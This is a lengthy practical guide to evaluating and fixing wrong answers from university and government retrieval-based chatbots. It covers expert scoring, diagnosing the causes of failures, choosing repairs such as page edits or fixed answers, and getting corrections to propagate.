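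Consistency, which the Government Digital Service includes under reliability, one of its six criteria, can't be scored from a single answer. To test it, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the replies by hand against prepared answers. Full Fact reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A university could ask its own short list of questions weekly, and its guide should name the groups whose rules differ, such as part-time and full-time students.

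Before using the guide, two or three experts should score the same answers separately. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had three people review the same 100 test questions and model answers twice, using a sample that covered different types of question. The second review can show whether reviewers agree with their own earlier judgements as well as with each other.

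Simple agreement can be deceptive when most answers are right. Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 100 answers wrong and agree on 86 of the 100. That sounds good, but between them they have called 17 answers wrong and they agree on only 3 of those. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These experts should not start scoring the real sample yet.

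The two scorers should keep their original scores and then discuss each disagreement. If one of them overlooked a rule, they can settle the matter by looking it up. If both know the rule but read the guide differently, the guide needs changing. The winter fuel answer is likely to cause this second kind of disagreement. It opened with "No" but later suggested checking whether total income was over the threshold, so one careful expert might call it incomplete and another misleading. LITRG worries that users will stop reading after the first line, so the guide could include an instruction to judge whether someone who read only the first sentence would go wrong.

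Sometimes the experts disagree because the institution's rule is unclear, or because two offices apply it differently. A third scorer's vote can't resolve that, so the experts should record the answer as "unresolved" until whoever has authority over the rule decides. Scoring the answer "incomplete" as a compromise between "right" and "wrong" would record a judgment that neither expert made.

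## Working out why an answer was wrong and what to change

Suppose a doctoral student asks her university's chatbot when she must submit her thesis to graduate in June, and it answers "1 May" when the deadline is 15 April. An expert who reads the log can mark the answer wrong in seconds, but staff still need to find the cause, because each possible fault needs a different repair. The graduate school may have announced the new date by email without putting it on a web page. The search may have returned the page for master's students instead of the right one. Or the model may have received the right page but copied a date from the wrong row of a table.

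Jiang and colleagues designed AskALCF, the evaluation software for Argonne's supercomputing chatbot. It uses the chatbot's logs to identify which part of the system caused each failure, then refers the failure to the team that can fix it.

### Two questions about the passages

The software asks whether the passages the search returned were enough to answer the user's question, and whether the information needed was anywhere in the collection. If the passages were enough, the error came from a later step. If they were not, but the information was in the collection, the search failed. If the information was not in the collection, someone needs to write it.

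The software judges the passages using the question and the results exactly as they were in the live conversation. It judges the collection by searching much more widely, rephrasing the question in several ways and matching by keyword as well as by meaning. It breaks a complicated question into the facts that an answer must contain, marks the essential ones and searches for each. This part of the software is never given the chatbot's answer, because a bad answer might make adequate passages look inadequate.

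A language model writes the rephrased versions, and when it wrote different ones on a second run, the final diagnosis changed for 16% of the chatbot's replies. Jiang and colleagues therefore stored one set of versions and reused it.

Domain staff can ask the same two questions by hand. A graduate school officer would open the log, read the passages and consider whether a new colleague could answer the student from them alone. If not, she would search for the missing rule, trying both the student's words and her office's. She also needs to ask the central team whether the page she finds is in the chatbot's index, since a page can be on the university's website but not in the index.

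The officer should also ask whether the passage is still true, because the other two questions alone would let an outdated page through. Last year's thesis deadlines, for example, would look sufficient.

### Five causes and who repairs them

Jiang and colleagues assign each failure to one of five causes.

| Cause | How it could produce the wrong thesis deadline | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No page in the collection gives the April date | The people who write the documentation, here the graduate school |
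| Retrieval | The right page exists, but the search returned the master's page | The team that runs the search |
| Prompt | The system instructions did not make the model ask which degree the student was taking | The team that maintains the instructions |
| Model | The model had the right passage and suitable instructions but copied the wrong date | The team that runs the model |
| Tools | The chatbot looks up deadlines in a calendar service, which had failed | The team that runs the service |

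At most universities, the central team or a vendor would be responsible for every cause of a wrong answer except missing knowledge. A false diagnosis of missing knowledge therefore wastes the time of department staff, who are asked to write something that may already exist. In an early trial of 97 replies, Argonne's software made this mistake ten times. Better evidence from the earlier checks reduced that to four.

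The software applies 28 rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits decides the cause. It checks for failed tools first, because an answer written during an outage is poor evidence about the model. It then checks whether the chatbot answered about the wrong computing facility or failed to ask for an essential detail, before moving to the two questions about the passages. It checks whether the answer was faithful and correct only if the passages were sufficient. Without this order, the software would attribute every bad answer written from useless passages to the model. The same caution applies to chatbots that search several times before answering, because a fault in a late step may come from an earlier one, according to *When Failures Propagate*.

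The rules can also return "no failure", which requires positive evidence that the answer was sound, or "unknown". Keeping the two separate is useful because a department that treated "unknown" as "no failure" would stop investigating the failures its software was least able to explain.

A second language model then audits the diagnosis. Unlike the rules, it can search the collection for fresh evidence. Its diagnosis differed from that of the rules on 354 of the 2,169 replies it audited, or 16.3%. Jiang and colleagues let it override the rules only for seven types of rule whose evidence it can check independently. Other disagreements go to a person. The researchers also tried letting it override the rules whenever it reported high confidence, but its confidence was often highest when it already agreed with the rules.

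### How far to trust the diagnosis

Jiang and colleagues ran the software on the same 2,174 replies from 1,229 sessions before and after improving it. The number of replies it could not diagnose fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%). Because the replies were the same in both runs, this does not mean that fewer were wrong. Much of the fall came from repairing the check on whether the passages were sufficient. In the earlier run, 729 replies had no verdict from this check, and 684 of those ended up as "unknown". With the revised check, the software classed 198 of the 684 as healthy, 150 as lacking documentation and 147 as search failures.

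A diagnosis can still be wrong, so the team compared 150 diagnoses with experts' judgements. Agreement rose from 108 (72%) to 123 (82%). On the 52 replies that the team had kept out of the design work, it rose from 35 (67%) to 40 (77%), but with so few replies the Wilson interval for the 77% runs from about 64% to 86%.

Chance may explain some of the improvement. The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. The first accepted change gave the auditing model its limited power to overrule the rules, and it gained nine replies. It reused stored judgements, so random variation between runs did not affect it. The other two gained only three replies each. In a separate test, a rewording that left the meaning unchanged altered 9 of 171 diagnoses on one run and 11 on another. But Jiang and colleagues named in advance the replies that each change should improve, which makes the small gains more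 credible.

The experts' judgements are also a weaker standard than they appear. Three scientists labelled the replies and a fourth settled disagreements, but about two thirds of the replies received a label from only one expert, so there was no second label to compare. All the replies came from one facility, and the team chose them to cover different kinds of failure, so the 82% figure can't be applied to the other 2,024. Some causes, including model and tool failures, were too rare in the sample for separate estimates. A university could reasonably use such software to decide where staff should look first, but it should not rewrite pages based on the software's output alone.

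In a separate set of real questions with reviewed reference answers, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the collection. The remaining 24% is an upper limit on what needed writing, because the test used a smaller collection than the live chatbot's. The split may differ at other institutions, especially those with little on their websites. Even so, the officer should look for an existing page before she writes a new one, because a duplicate adds another candidate to the search and another date for her office to update.

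After a failed search, giving the model more passages can help only up to a point. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that as the number of passages grew, the right one was included more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then declined. The model still had to pick out the right evidence from more distracting text. Domain staff can help the central team by reporting which page the search should have found and by putting the words students use in that page's headings.

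### Choosing a repair

Once staff know the cause, they can often choose between several repairs. After a search failure, the graduate school could report the problem, add a fixed answer about thesis deadlines, or do both. There are six main repairs, apart from work on the search or a broken tool.

| Repair | When it suits | Main side effects | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source page | The page is missing, outdated or unclear | Everyone who reads the page sees the change, and older copies elsewhere may survive | The department that owns the page |
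| Add a fixed answer | Many people ask the question and it has one right answer | The software may use it for a slightly different question, and it does not change when the page does | Domain staff, if the product allows it |
| Add the corrected reply to the searched collection | The correction is useful for many related questions, and staff cannot easily edit the source | The search may miss it, and the rule now exists in two places | Domain staff or the central team |
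| Change the system instructions | The chatbot makes the same mistake on many subjects | Every generated answer may change | The central team |
| Narrow the scope | Answers on a subject remain unsafe, or each case needs a person's decision | Users lose correct answers too | The central team, with the answer owner |
| Alter the model | The model fails even with good passages and instructions | Answers on unrelated subjects may change | The central team or the vendor |

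When an answer is wrong because the source page is wrong, editing that page is usually the best repair, because it also corrects what people read without the chatbot. If staff publish the new rule but leave the old page in the collection, the chatbot may still give the outdated answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 rules and recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had changed. They found questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave it a genuine but outdated document. One model stopped giving the correct answer to 30% of these questions, and another to 37%. Stronger models were also affected, with GPT-5.5 getting 74 of 83 medical questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the document. Institutional chatbots are probably at least as vulnerable, because a model is unlikely to have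 learned one university's thesis deadline in training and so has no other information that contradicts the old page.

Sometimes the old page has to stay, because students who enrolled under earlier regulations may still be subject to them. The page should then state when and to whom each rule applies. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with different current dates, and the dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the document's end date was explicit, one large model switched to the new rule in all 50 cases. Another did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a table did. Smaller models improved less. The graduate school could therefore write "The 1 May deadline applied until 31 August 2026. From 1 September 2026 the deadline is 15 April." Both sentences should be in the same section so that the software keeps them together, and the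 central team should make sure the model receives today's date.

A page editor must also consider readers with other questions. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) chose not to edit their customers' documents when correcting business support chatbots, because changing one sentence can disrupt a multi-step procedure. That risk is a good reason to have the page's owner make the edit, but it doesn't justify leaving a false sentence online.

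### Fixed answers and where they spill over

A fixed answer is the most predictable repair because the model doesn't rewrite it. Singhal explains in *How do I update an answer of the Chatbot?* that staff using Goodkind's chatbot for colleges can find a question, edit the response and approve it. The chatbot then uses the new response for similar questions. Singhal advises staff to attach it to a specific question, such as when classes start for one programme, so that it doesn't affect answers about when classes start in general. The chatbot could similarly give a fixed answer about doctoral theses to a master's student who asks, "When is my thesis due?"

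Research on stored replies suggests that this risk is real but easy to overestimate. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) examined cases in which software reused a reply because a new question resembled an old one. Human reviewers checked 75 matches that the test data labelled wrong but a language model judged to be the same question, and found that 66 of the replies could be reused unchanged. Questions that were broader or narrower than the original accounted for no more than 6% of the apparent errors. But these were general web queries, such as requests for a credit card login page. University rules often depend on one word, such as "doctoral" or "part-time", so the officer should try the fixed answer on a few similar questions.

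Changes to the underlying rule are a more serious problem. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a simple system for reusing replies gave wrong answers to 15.5% of exact repeats, 22% of rephrased questions, and 35% of questions asked after the source documents had changed. The stored replies were machine-generated, so staff approval should prevent some of these errors, but it can't protect an answer whose source changes later. When the software checked each stored reply against the current evidence before using it, all three error rates fell to zero. Institutions should ask vendors for a similar check, or at least for an alert when a page behind a fixed answer changes.

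### Corrected replies in the searched collection

Staff can also save a corrected reply among the documents that the chatbot searches. The model reads it along with other passages and writes a new answer each time. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025) describes a teaching assistant, MARK, that works this way. An instructor selects past replies by date, types a better version and clicks "Save". The software adds the text to the collection and updates the indexes for keywords and meaning, so the chatbot can use the correction for later questions.

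Lian used MARK in a fluid mechanics course in autumn 2023. Few students adopted it, and Lian did not measure whether the instructors' corrections improved later answers. MARK therefore shows that the method is easy to use, but not how well it works. Students often asked about exam schedules and homework deadlines that were already in the syllabus. Saving a correction about an exam date would create a second copy of the date, and the instructor would have to update both if the exam moved.

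Saving a correction also doesn't guarantee that the search will find it. Hazoom and colleagues added short factual corrections to the collections behind support chatbots at seven companies. When real users later asked about the same points, the search found a plainly written correction only 52% of the time. After the researchers' software had tested and reworded each entry, the search found the correction 77% of the time. Half of the companies' collections held about 450,000 documents or more, so corrections might be easier to find in a small university's collection. After saving a correction, the officer should still ask the original question again in different words.

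Some replies, such as the registrar's exception for a bereaved student, apply to only one case and should not be saved. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support system that stores answers from human analysts' conversations with customers and deletes entries that could mislead later users.

Conflicting corrections can also make answers worse. In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) stored both a right and a wrong correction for the same question. Accuracy on one set of questions fell from 49.2% to 43.9%, and results on two other sets also worsened. Before saving a correction, staff should search for earlier ones on the same rule and remove any that conflict with the new one.

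The central team may be tempted to fill a gap by adding a whole website to the collection, which is a much larger change than adding one new reply. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, expanded a searchable web collection from one section to seven and asked the same 400 questions before and after. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but 40 questions received consistently different answers, some better and some worse. Few universities would enlarge a collection this much, but those adding a large site should compare individual answers as well as the average score.

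This method is most useful when a correction applies to many people but the source where it belongs, such as a vendor's manual, is hard to edit. If the graduate school owns the page, it should normally correct the page instead.

### Instructions and scope

Staff corrections often mix a fact with advice on how the chatbot should behave, as in "The doctoral deadline is 15 April, and you should have asked which degree she was taking." *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes software that separates the two, storing factual statements for the search and extracting general guidelines that could go into the instructions. Staff can also do this without the software. In this example, they would put the deadline on a page and might add "Ask which degree before giving a deadline" to the system instructions.

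Even a sensible instruction can cause new errors. Argonne's chatbot often asked users for more detail when it already had enough information. In tests, an instruction that reduced these questions also made the chatbot fail more often to ask necessary ones. An instruction to rely on the documents can be harmful when the documents are old. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, telling two models to follow the document raised the share of correct answers they abandoned from 30% to 66% for one and from 37% to 75% for the other. The instruction still helps prevent invented facts, so the central team should keep it and ask departments to remove old pages.

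Narrowing the chatbot's scope is suitable when no other repair makes its answers on a subject safe enough, or when a question needs a decision only a person can make. If the graduate school had several sets of deadlines and could not yet say which applied to whom, the chatbot could send deadline questions to the school's office. The central team should keep the restriction narrow, because blocking every question that contains "thesis" would also remove correct answers about page margins and binding. Where guidance is thin, the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer that admits its limits, or no answer, to misleading information. Of the two, a partial answer is often better for a student, as long as it tells her where to get the rest.

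### Why retraining rarely suits a deadline

Staff could also try to have the model taught the right date, which means changing its weights, the numbers that hold its knowledge and that training adjusts. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on new examples. Model editing aims to make a more precise change. According to the definition in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), an edited model should give the new answer to the chosen question and keep its previous answers to unrelated ones.

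Recent experiments show how hard it is to teach a model new facts while preserving its earlier facts and general skills. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on 20 invented facts, one after another. When the training repeated each fact in the same words, the model finished with 1% accuracy on questions about the first 19. Training on varied wordings and examples raised this to 46%, but the model's average score on a separate test of general skills fell from 81% to 62%. After the repetitive training, many wrong answers contained a fact the model had learned later. A university chatbot trained this way could answer a student's question about her thesis with the library's new closing time.

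The original model did much better when the researchers included the relevant fact with the question. It then answered up to 91% of questions correctly, though by a more lenient standard than the one used for the 46% figure. Retrieval also gives the model the relevant fact along with the question.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared the methods on real events from 2024 and 2025. Without help, the model they tested answered 11% of simple questions about these events correctly. Three editing methods scored between 3% and 11%, fine-tuning 71% and ordinary retrieval 80%. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on questions about earlier events from 46% to 35%. Retrieval did even worse on those, at 11%, apparently because the collection covered only the recent period. This is another reason for a university to keep old regulations in its collection, clearly labelled, if they still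 apply to some students.

Edits that appear to work can also fail in use. *EtCon* (2025) explains that researchers often test an edited model by giving it the correct beginning of an answer. When the model has to write the whole answer itself, the old fact may return. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also increase false answers on other subjects, which *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes to forgetting.

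Most of these experiments used small or older models. Larger ones may retain more, but the practical difficulties would remain. As Bang and colleagues point out, the chatbot keeps giving a wrong deadline while the model is training. The graduate school cannot inspect the weights to see which date they contain, and it cannot easily undo one fact among hundreds. An institution that uses a commercial model may not be able to change the weights at all. Retraining better suits things that change slowly, such as the format of an answer.

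If the current model repeatedly misreads tables that the search has correctly supplied, replacing it with a better one may solve the problem for every department at once. But a new model will also change answers that were already right, so the central team shouldn't replace the model to correct a single date.

### GOV.UK Chat and the case against single fixes

The graduate school could correct its deadline today with a prewritten answer, but the Government Digital Service rejects this kind of repair for GOV.UK Chat. The team wrote in May 2026 that because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages, "we cannot make ad-hoc fixes to the product targeted at specific queries." It wants each change to improve the chatbot on at least one of six quality criteria without making it worse on the others.

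This is a sound policy for a service of that size. The central team doesn't know every tax and benefit rule, so it would have to ask a department to approve each fixed answer, and ask again whenever the rule changed, even though the department already maintains a page on the same rule. Thousands of fixed answers would amount to a second version of GOV.UK, and people would get different advice depending on which version the software used.

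Correcting a single answer can also hide a general fault. If the search returns the master's page when someone asks about a doctoral deadline, it may do the same for questions about doctoral fees and examiners. Correcting only the deadline answer would stop the complaints that might have revealed the wider problem. Argonne found that most missing facts were already in its collection, so one improvement to the search could correct answers on many subjects. This supports the Government Digital Service's position.

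The case for fixed answers is stronger at a university or a single office because the people who know the rule can write the reply and review it when the rule changes. In Argonne's logs, the five largest groups of questions with at least one diagnosed problem accounted for 106 of the 1,229 sessions, or about 9%, so a few carefully written replies could have reached a noticeable share of users. But the sessions opened with 927 different questions, far too many for staff to cover one at a time.

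A fixed answer is worth having even for a rare question if a mistake could leave someone without a visa and the rule is the same for everyone who asks. It works poorly for a question, even a common one, whose answer depends on income, age and family circumstances, because the reply would be either very long or incomplete. General repairs are also better for subjects whose pages change every week, unless the software checks fixed answers against those pages.

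The Government Digital Service's position is weak when a department's page is already right but GOV.UK Chat still gives a harmful answer, because a general improvement could take weeks to develop. In the meantime, the department can try to make its page harder to misread, and the central team can stop the chatbot from answering on that subject. A temporary fixed answer with an owner and an expiry date would sometimes help users more than a refusal, and a few of these would not create a second GOV.UK.

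The officer at the graduate school can decide what to change by asking the chatbot three or four related questions, such as the doctoral fee and the deadline for naming examiners. If only the submission date is wrong, a fixed answer may be all she needs. If the chatbot confuses doctoral and master's rules each time, she should still add a fixed answer to protect this year's students, but also send the central team all the questions, with the page the search should have found for each.

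## Getting a correction into later answers and testing it

A student accounts office can correct a refund deadline on its web page in a minute, but the chatbot searches its own copy of the page. Students who ask about refunds will get the old date until the software replaces that copy. The old date may also remain in documents and replies that the office has forgotten about.

### From an edited page to the next answer

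On GOV.UK, the update begins as soon as an editor publishes a change. The Government Digital Service's developer documentation, *govuk-chat*, describes the steps. The publishing software sends a message with the new version of the page to a queue, and GOV.UK Chat's software collects it from there. Messages can arrive out of order, so the software checks that it doesn't already hold a newer version. It also checks that the page is in English, belongs to a supported type and isn't marked as withdrawn. If the page fails any of these last three checks, the software deletes any passages it holds from that page. Otherwise it splits the page into passages at the headings, compares them with those in the index and updates only the ones that have changed. It computes an embedding for each new passage, and the next search can find that passage.

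This method has no built-in waiting period, but a correction can still get lost. The software puts a message back in the queue and tries again after an error its developers anticipated, but discards the message after any other error, because a developer must first repair the code. The index would then keep the old passage even though the department's page was right. The developers receive an error report, but the department may not, which is another reason to ask the chatbot the question again after an edit.

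Campus chatbots often re-read web pages on a schedule. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, the software reads the university's websites every 24 hours, according to ZenML. The supplier, Gravyty, advertises the same interval in *The AI That Actually Shows Up for Students*. The financial aid chatbot described in UW–Madison's *University financial aid offices use AI to help with FAQs* also reads the office's page daily.

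Other products take longer to pick up a correction or depend on staff remembering to refresh the content. Chico State's *Writing Effective Knowledge Base Articles for CatBot* describes a weekly scan for the California university's IT support chatbot. The scan reads text but not pictures, so a new date on a poster will not reach the chatbot unless the author also types it into the image's description. Staff using the admissions chatbot described in CollegeVine's *Refreshing your assets* press a button to refresh each page. If a page has moved, the refresh produces an error, and the chatbot presumably keeps its old copy until somebody enters the new address. Moveworks, which sells workplace chatbots, publishes best-case and worst-case update times for each type of content.

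Staff can usually change fixed answers faster than they can change pages. Edits to fixed answers take effect within seconds in a chatbot for the University of Georgia's Hospitality and Food Industry Management programme, according to its manual, *Editing Cache Entries*.

| Chatbot or supplier | What staff change | When later answers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Web page | Once the software has processed the message |
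| Santa Barbara | Web page | After the next daily reading |
| Chico State | Help article | A few hours after the next weekly scan |
| CollegeVine | Web page | After staff refresh it, which the company advises at least quarterly for changed pages |
| Moveworks | Help article | 4 to 48 hours |
| Moveworks | Fixed answer | 6 to 48 hours |
| Moveworks | Outside source | 24 hours to 7 days |
| Ocelot | Rewritten library reply | About 15 minutes |
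| Georgia programme | Fixed answer | Seconds |

GOV.UK Chat drops a withdrawn page automatically, but excluding a page that stays online takes two steps. Developers add the page to a list, then run a separate command to delete its passages from the index, according to another page of *govuk-chat*. A department that asks for a page to be taken out of its chatbot should therefore ask whether the old passages have been deleted too.

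### Where the old refund date survives

In this invented example, a university moves its full-refund deadline from 15 September to 11 September. The student accounts office corrects its web page at 09:00 on Tuesday 1 September, and the chatbot re-reads the website at 02:00 each night. The old date is still in a PDF handbook, a fixed answer, a Spanish translation of the page, and a stored reply (an answer the software generated earlier and kept for reuse).

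The date a student gets depends mainly on which source the software checks first. Like Ocelot's software, the Georgia programme's chatbot checks its fixed answers before it searches any documents, according to HFIM Admin Panel's *Cache Management Overview*. In a system like this, if the office corrects the page but not the fixed answer, students whose questions match the fixed answer will still get the old date.

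A stored reply also takes precedence over the page, because software like that in Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* reuses it without generating a new answer. A student who asks about refunds on Wednesday morning could get an answer that the software wrote on Monday. If a product uses both fixed answers and stored replies, the central team needs to find out which it checks first.

If neither matches, the software searches the index, which contains both the corrected page and the PDF. It may rank either one higher, because passages that differ only in the date score almost equally, and the model may receive both. *HoH* (2025), a set of tests on outdated information, found that searches that ignored time returned outdated passages slightly more often than current ones. The outdated passages also harmed the answers far more than merely distracting passages did. Ranking newer documents higher,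 as GOV.UK Chat does, helps unless someone has recently uploaded the old handbook again.

The translation matters most to students who ask in Spanish, because the Spanish page may match their wording best. They could keep getting 15 September as the date after the office has corrected every English copy. GOV.UK Chat's index avoids this problem by leaving out pages in other languages, but that also excludes correct translations.

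The old date can also remain in a student's own conversation. GOV.UK Chat uses a person's previous messages to interpret new questions, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which advises clearing the chat before starting a new subject. If a campus chatbot works similarly and also draws on its own earlier answers, a student who received the old date on Monday might see it again when she asks a follow-up question on Wednesday.

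| Copy with the old date | Who could get it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Anyone whose question matches it | Student accounts edits or deactivates it |
| Stored reply | Anyone who asks something similar before it expires | The central team clears it |
| PDF handbook | Anyone whose question reaches the search | The owner replaces the file, and the software re-reads the site |
| Spanish page | Mainly students who ask in Spanish | A translator corrects it, and the software re-reads the site |
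| Earlier conversation | The student who is having it | She starts a new chat |

The order of the repairs matters too. The office should correct the fixed answer first, because it overrides the search and can be live in minutes. It should replace the PDF and the translation before 02:00 so that the software picks up all three documents on the same night. The central team should clear stored replies after the new passages are in the index. If it clears them at 09:05 on Tuesday, the software will answer the next student's question from the old passages and store that answer.

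Someone also has to find the copies. Before launching its chatbot, Bates College in Maine asked its web editors to run a report of pages that nobody had edited for years and to sort uploaded files by date to find old PDFs (Bates, 2024). Searching the site for "15 September" would find copies that such a report misses, such as those on recently edited pages. At Santa Barbara, one department's chatbot can inherit answers from another's, so the student accounts office should ask whether other departments have written their own versions.

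### Counting the people who get the old date

There are 17 hours between 09:00 on Tuesday and 02:00 on Wednesday, when the software re-reads the site. If four people an hour ask about the refund deadline during that time and all of them get the old date, 68 people will have the wrong deadline. Editing the page at 09:00 rather than 16:00 doesn't reduce that number, because the software collects either edit at 02:00.

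A steady four questions an hour is a simplification. If 70% of the university's 96 daily questions arrived between 09:00 and 17:00, in line with Santa Barbara's share in business hours, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 16 hours, about 83 people would get the old date. If the scan were weekly and had last run at 02:00 on the day of the edit, the wait would be 161 hours, and at four questions an hour 644 people would get the old date.

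The delay before the edit can be longer still. Suppose the finance committee changed the deadline at 09:00 on Friday 28 August, the student accounts office noticed the outdated page at 09:00 on Monday, and its manager approved the new wording on Tuesday morning. The total is

people misinformed = questions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to approve + hours to update)

= 4 × (72 + 24 + 17) = 452.

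Only 68 of the 452, or 15%, got the old date because the software had not yet re-read the corrected page. An instant update like GOV.UK Chat's would have prevented those 68 cases, but noticing the problem a day earlier would have prevented 96. The easiest improvement is probably for the committee to tell the office about the new date before it takes effect, so the office can prepare the correction.

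If the old fixed answer is an Ocelot library reply, the office can also rewrite it to give students the new date before the morning. The rewritten reply would take 15 minutes to go live, and only one person would ask in that time. A new question would have to wait for Ocelot's moderators. Students whose questions didn't match the fixed answer would still get the old date until the morning.

### Matching fixed answers to questions

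Software usually decides whether a question matches a fixed answer by comparing embeddings and applying a threshold. The Georgia programme's chatbot requires a similarity of at least 70%. Suppose the fixed answer belongs to the question "When is the last day for a full tuition refund?" The question "When is the last day for a full housing refund?" differs by only one word and might score 90%, while "i'm quitting chem, do i get my money back" might score 65%. (These scores are invented.) The student asking about housing would then get the tuition deadline, and the one dropping chemistry wouldn't get the fixed answer.

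No threshold can fix this, because the question that shouldn't match scores higher than the one that should. Raising the threshold above 90% stops the housing question from matching but also excludes more of the ways students ask about tuition. Lowering it to 65% makes the chemistry question match, but questions about other subjects then match too.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* shows how severe the trade-off can be when software reuses stored replies. On short search queries, with a threshold of 0.80, the software reused a reply for 85.6% of queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the error rate to 1.37%, but it also cut reuse to 10.9% of queries. On prompts from a chatbot comparison site, which were less easily confused with one another, the error rate at 0.80 was 11.4%. Student questions such as "refund deadline" resemble search queries more than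 these prompts, so an institution should expect results closer to those for search queries.

*TweakLLM* (2025) found the same pattern in pairs of similar questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the reused replies did not accurately answer the new question. In a configuration with a threshold of 0.97, only 3% failed, but the software found just a fifth of the possible matches. To fix this, the researchers have a small language model adapt the old reply to the new question. That suits general questions better than refund rules, because the office could no longer be sure that students see the approved wording.

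An institution can't simply copy a threshold from one of these studies, because different embedding models score the same pair of questions differently. A 70% threshold in one product may be much stricter than 70% in another. The questions also change. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) report in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that fixed thresholds exceeded their permitted error rate on new streams of questions. Their method keeps adjusting the threshold as it learns which replies were wrong. A university without such software could recheck its matches at the start of each term, when new students bring new questions.

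Domain staff can improve the matching without changing the threshold by adding other phrasings of the question. The Georgia manual suggests 5 to 15 for an important answer, including misspellings and casual wording. If the office adds "do I get my money back if I drop a class", the chemistry question has a closer phrasing to match. The office should also write a separate fixed answer about housing refunds, so that the housing question has a better match than the tuition answer. However, each new phrasing widens the range of questions an answer can match, and the manual warns that too many entries lead to false matches.

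The Georgia software lets staff rate their confidence in each fixed answer, and answers rated below 0.70 are less likely to match. If someone doubts a refund date, deactivating the answer until the date has been checked is safer than lowering its rating, because some students would still receive the answer at a lower rating.

### Expiry dates and reversals

The effect of an expiry date on a fixed answer depends on the product. In Ocelot, the company's original answer replaces an expired reply. In the Georgia programme's software, the date is only a reminder to review the answer, and the chatbot keeps giving it after the date passes. The manual recommends seven days for current deadlines and 180 days for permanent facts such as a mission statement. If a refund answer was due for review on 8 September, the chatbot could still be giving students the September deadline in November.

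Staff should therefore find out what their software does before relying on an expiry date. They could also word answers about deadlines so that they stay true after the deadline passes. In November, "The last day for a full refund in autumn 2026 is 11 September" is still true, though of little use, while "You have until 11 September" is misleading.

Corrections can be wrong too, and a system that updates overnight is slow to reverse them. Suppose the office types 1 September instead of 11 September on its page, and the software collects the mistake at 02:00. The office notices and corrects the page at 09:00, but the chatbot will use the wrong date until 02:00 the following day. If four people an hour ask about the date, 96 will get the wrong answer.

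Staff can reverse a change to a fixed answer more quickly if they have kept the previous text. The Georgia software has no undo button, but its activity log records each old and new value, so staff can copy the earlier wording back. The software also has three similar-looking controls with very different effects. "Deactivate" stops the chatbot from using an answer but keeps it for later. "Delete" destroys the answer and its history. "Clear Redis" removes only a temporary copy, so the chatbot fetches the same answer from its main database the next time somebody asks, and students see no change.

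### Telling people who have already had the wrong answer

The log can show how many students received the old refund date, but it may not show who they are. Student Health's follow-up form at Santa Barbara, for example, covers only questions that the chatbot passed to staff. In principle, GOV.UK Chat is better able to trace affected users. They sign in with a government account, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, and the service stores questions and answers for 12 months. But DSIT's record of the service describes no procedure for telling users that an answer has been corrected. Users also lose access to a chat when they clear it, so they can't always check what they were told.

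A university can often reach the right people without identifying who used the chatbot. The student accounts office could write to everyone enrolled this term with the new deadline and a note that the chatbot gave a different date until 2 September. A text message may work better than an email. Santa Barbara texted 75 students who had not registered for an advising day, and about 30% signed up and attended, a much higher response than its email campaigns got. The trial was small, so another university may not get the same rate. The notice could also go in the chatbot's welcome message, which departments at Santa Barbara already use for timely announcements.

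A notice is not enough for a student who relied on the old date and can no longer meet the new one. The university could honour 15 September for anyone who received that answer, and use the log to confirm claims from students who didn't take a screenshot. It would probably have to pay a few refunds. Air Canada refused to do something similar for Jake Moffatt and lost the tribunal case he brought against it.

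### Testing a correction

To test the new refund date, the office needs to ask the chatbot the question it originally got wrong, rewordings of that question, and related questions whose answers should stay the same. The rewordings show whether the correction reaches students who ask differently.

| Type of question | Invented example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The one that failed | "When is the last day for a full refund?" | 11 September |
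| Reworded | "if i drop chem by when do i get all my money back" | 11 September |
| In another language | The first question in Spanish | 11 September |
| Containing the old date | "I have until 15 September for a full refund, right?" | No, until 11 September |
| Nearby | "When is the last day for a full housing refund?" | The housing deadline, unchanged |
| Nearby | "What was the refund deadline last year?" | Last year's date, unchanged |

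Users are a better source of the rewordings than staff. Departments at Santa Barbara wanted to test their chatbots with colleagues, but the university made them bring in students, who used slang and asked about subjects the staff had not expected. The log is another good source of real wording.

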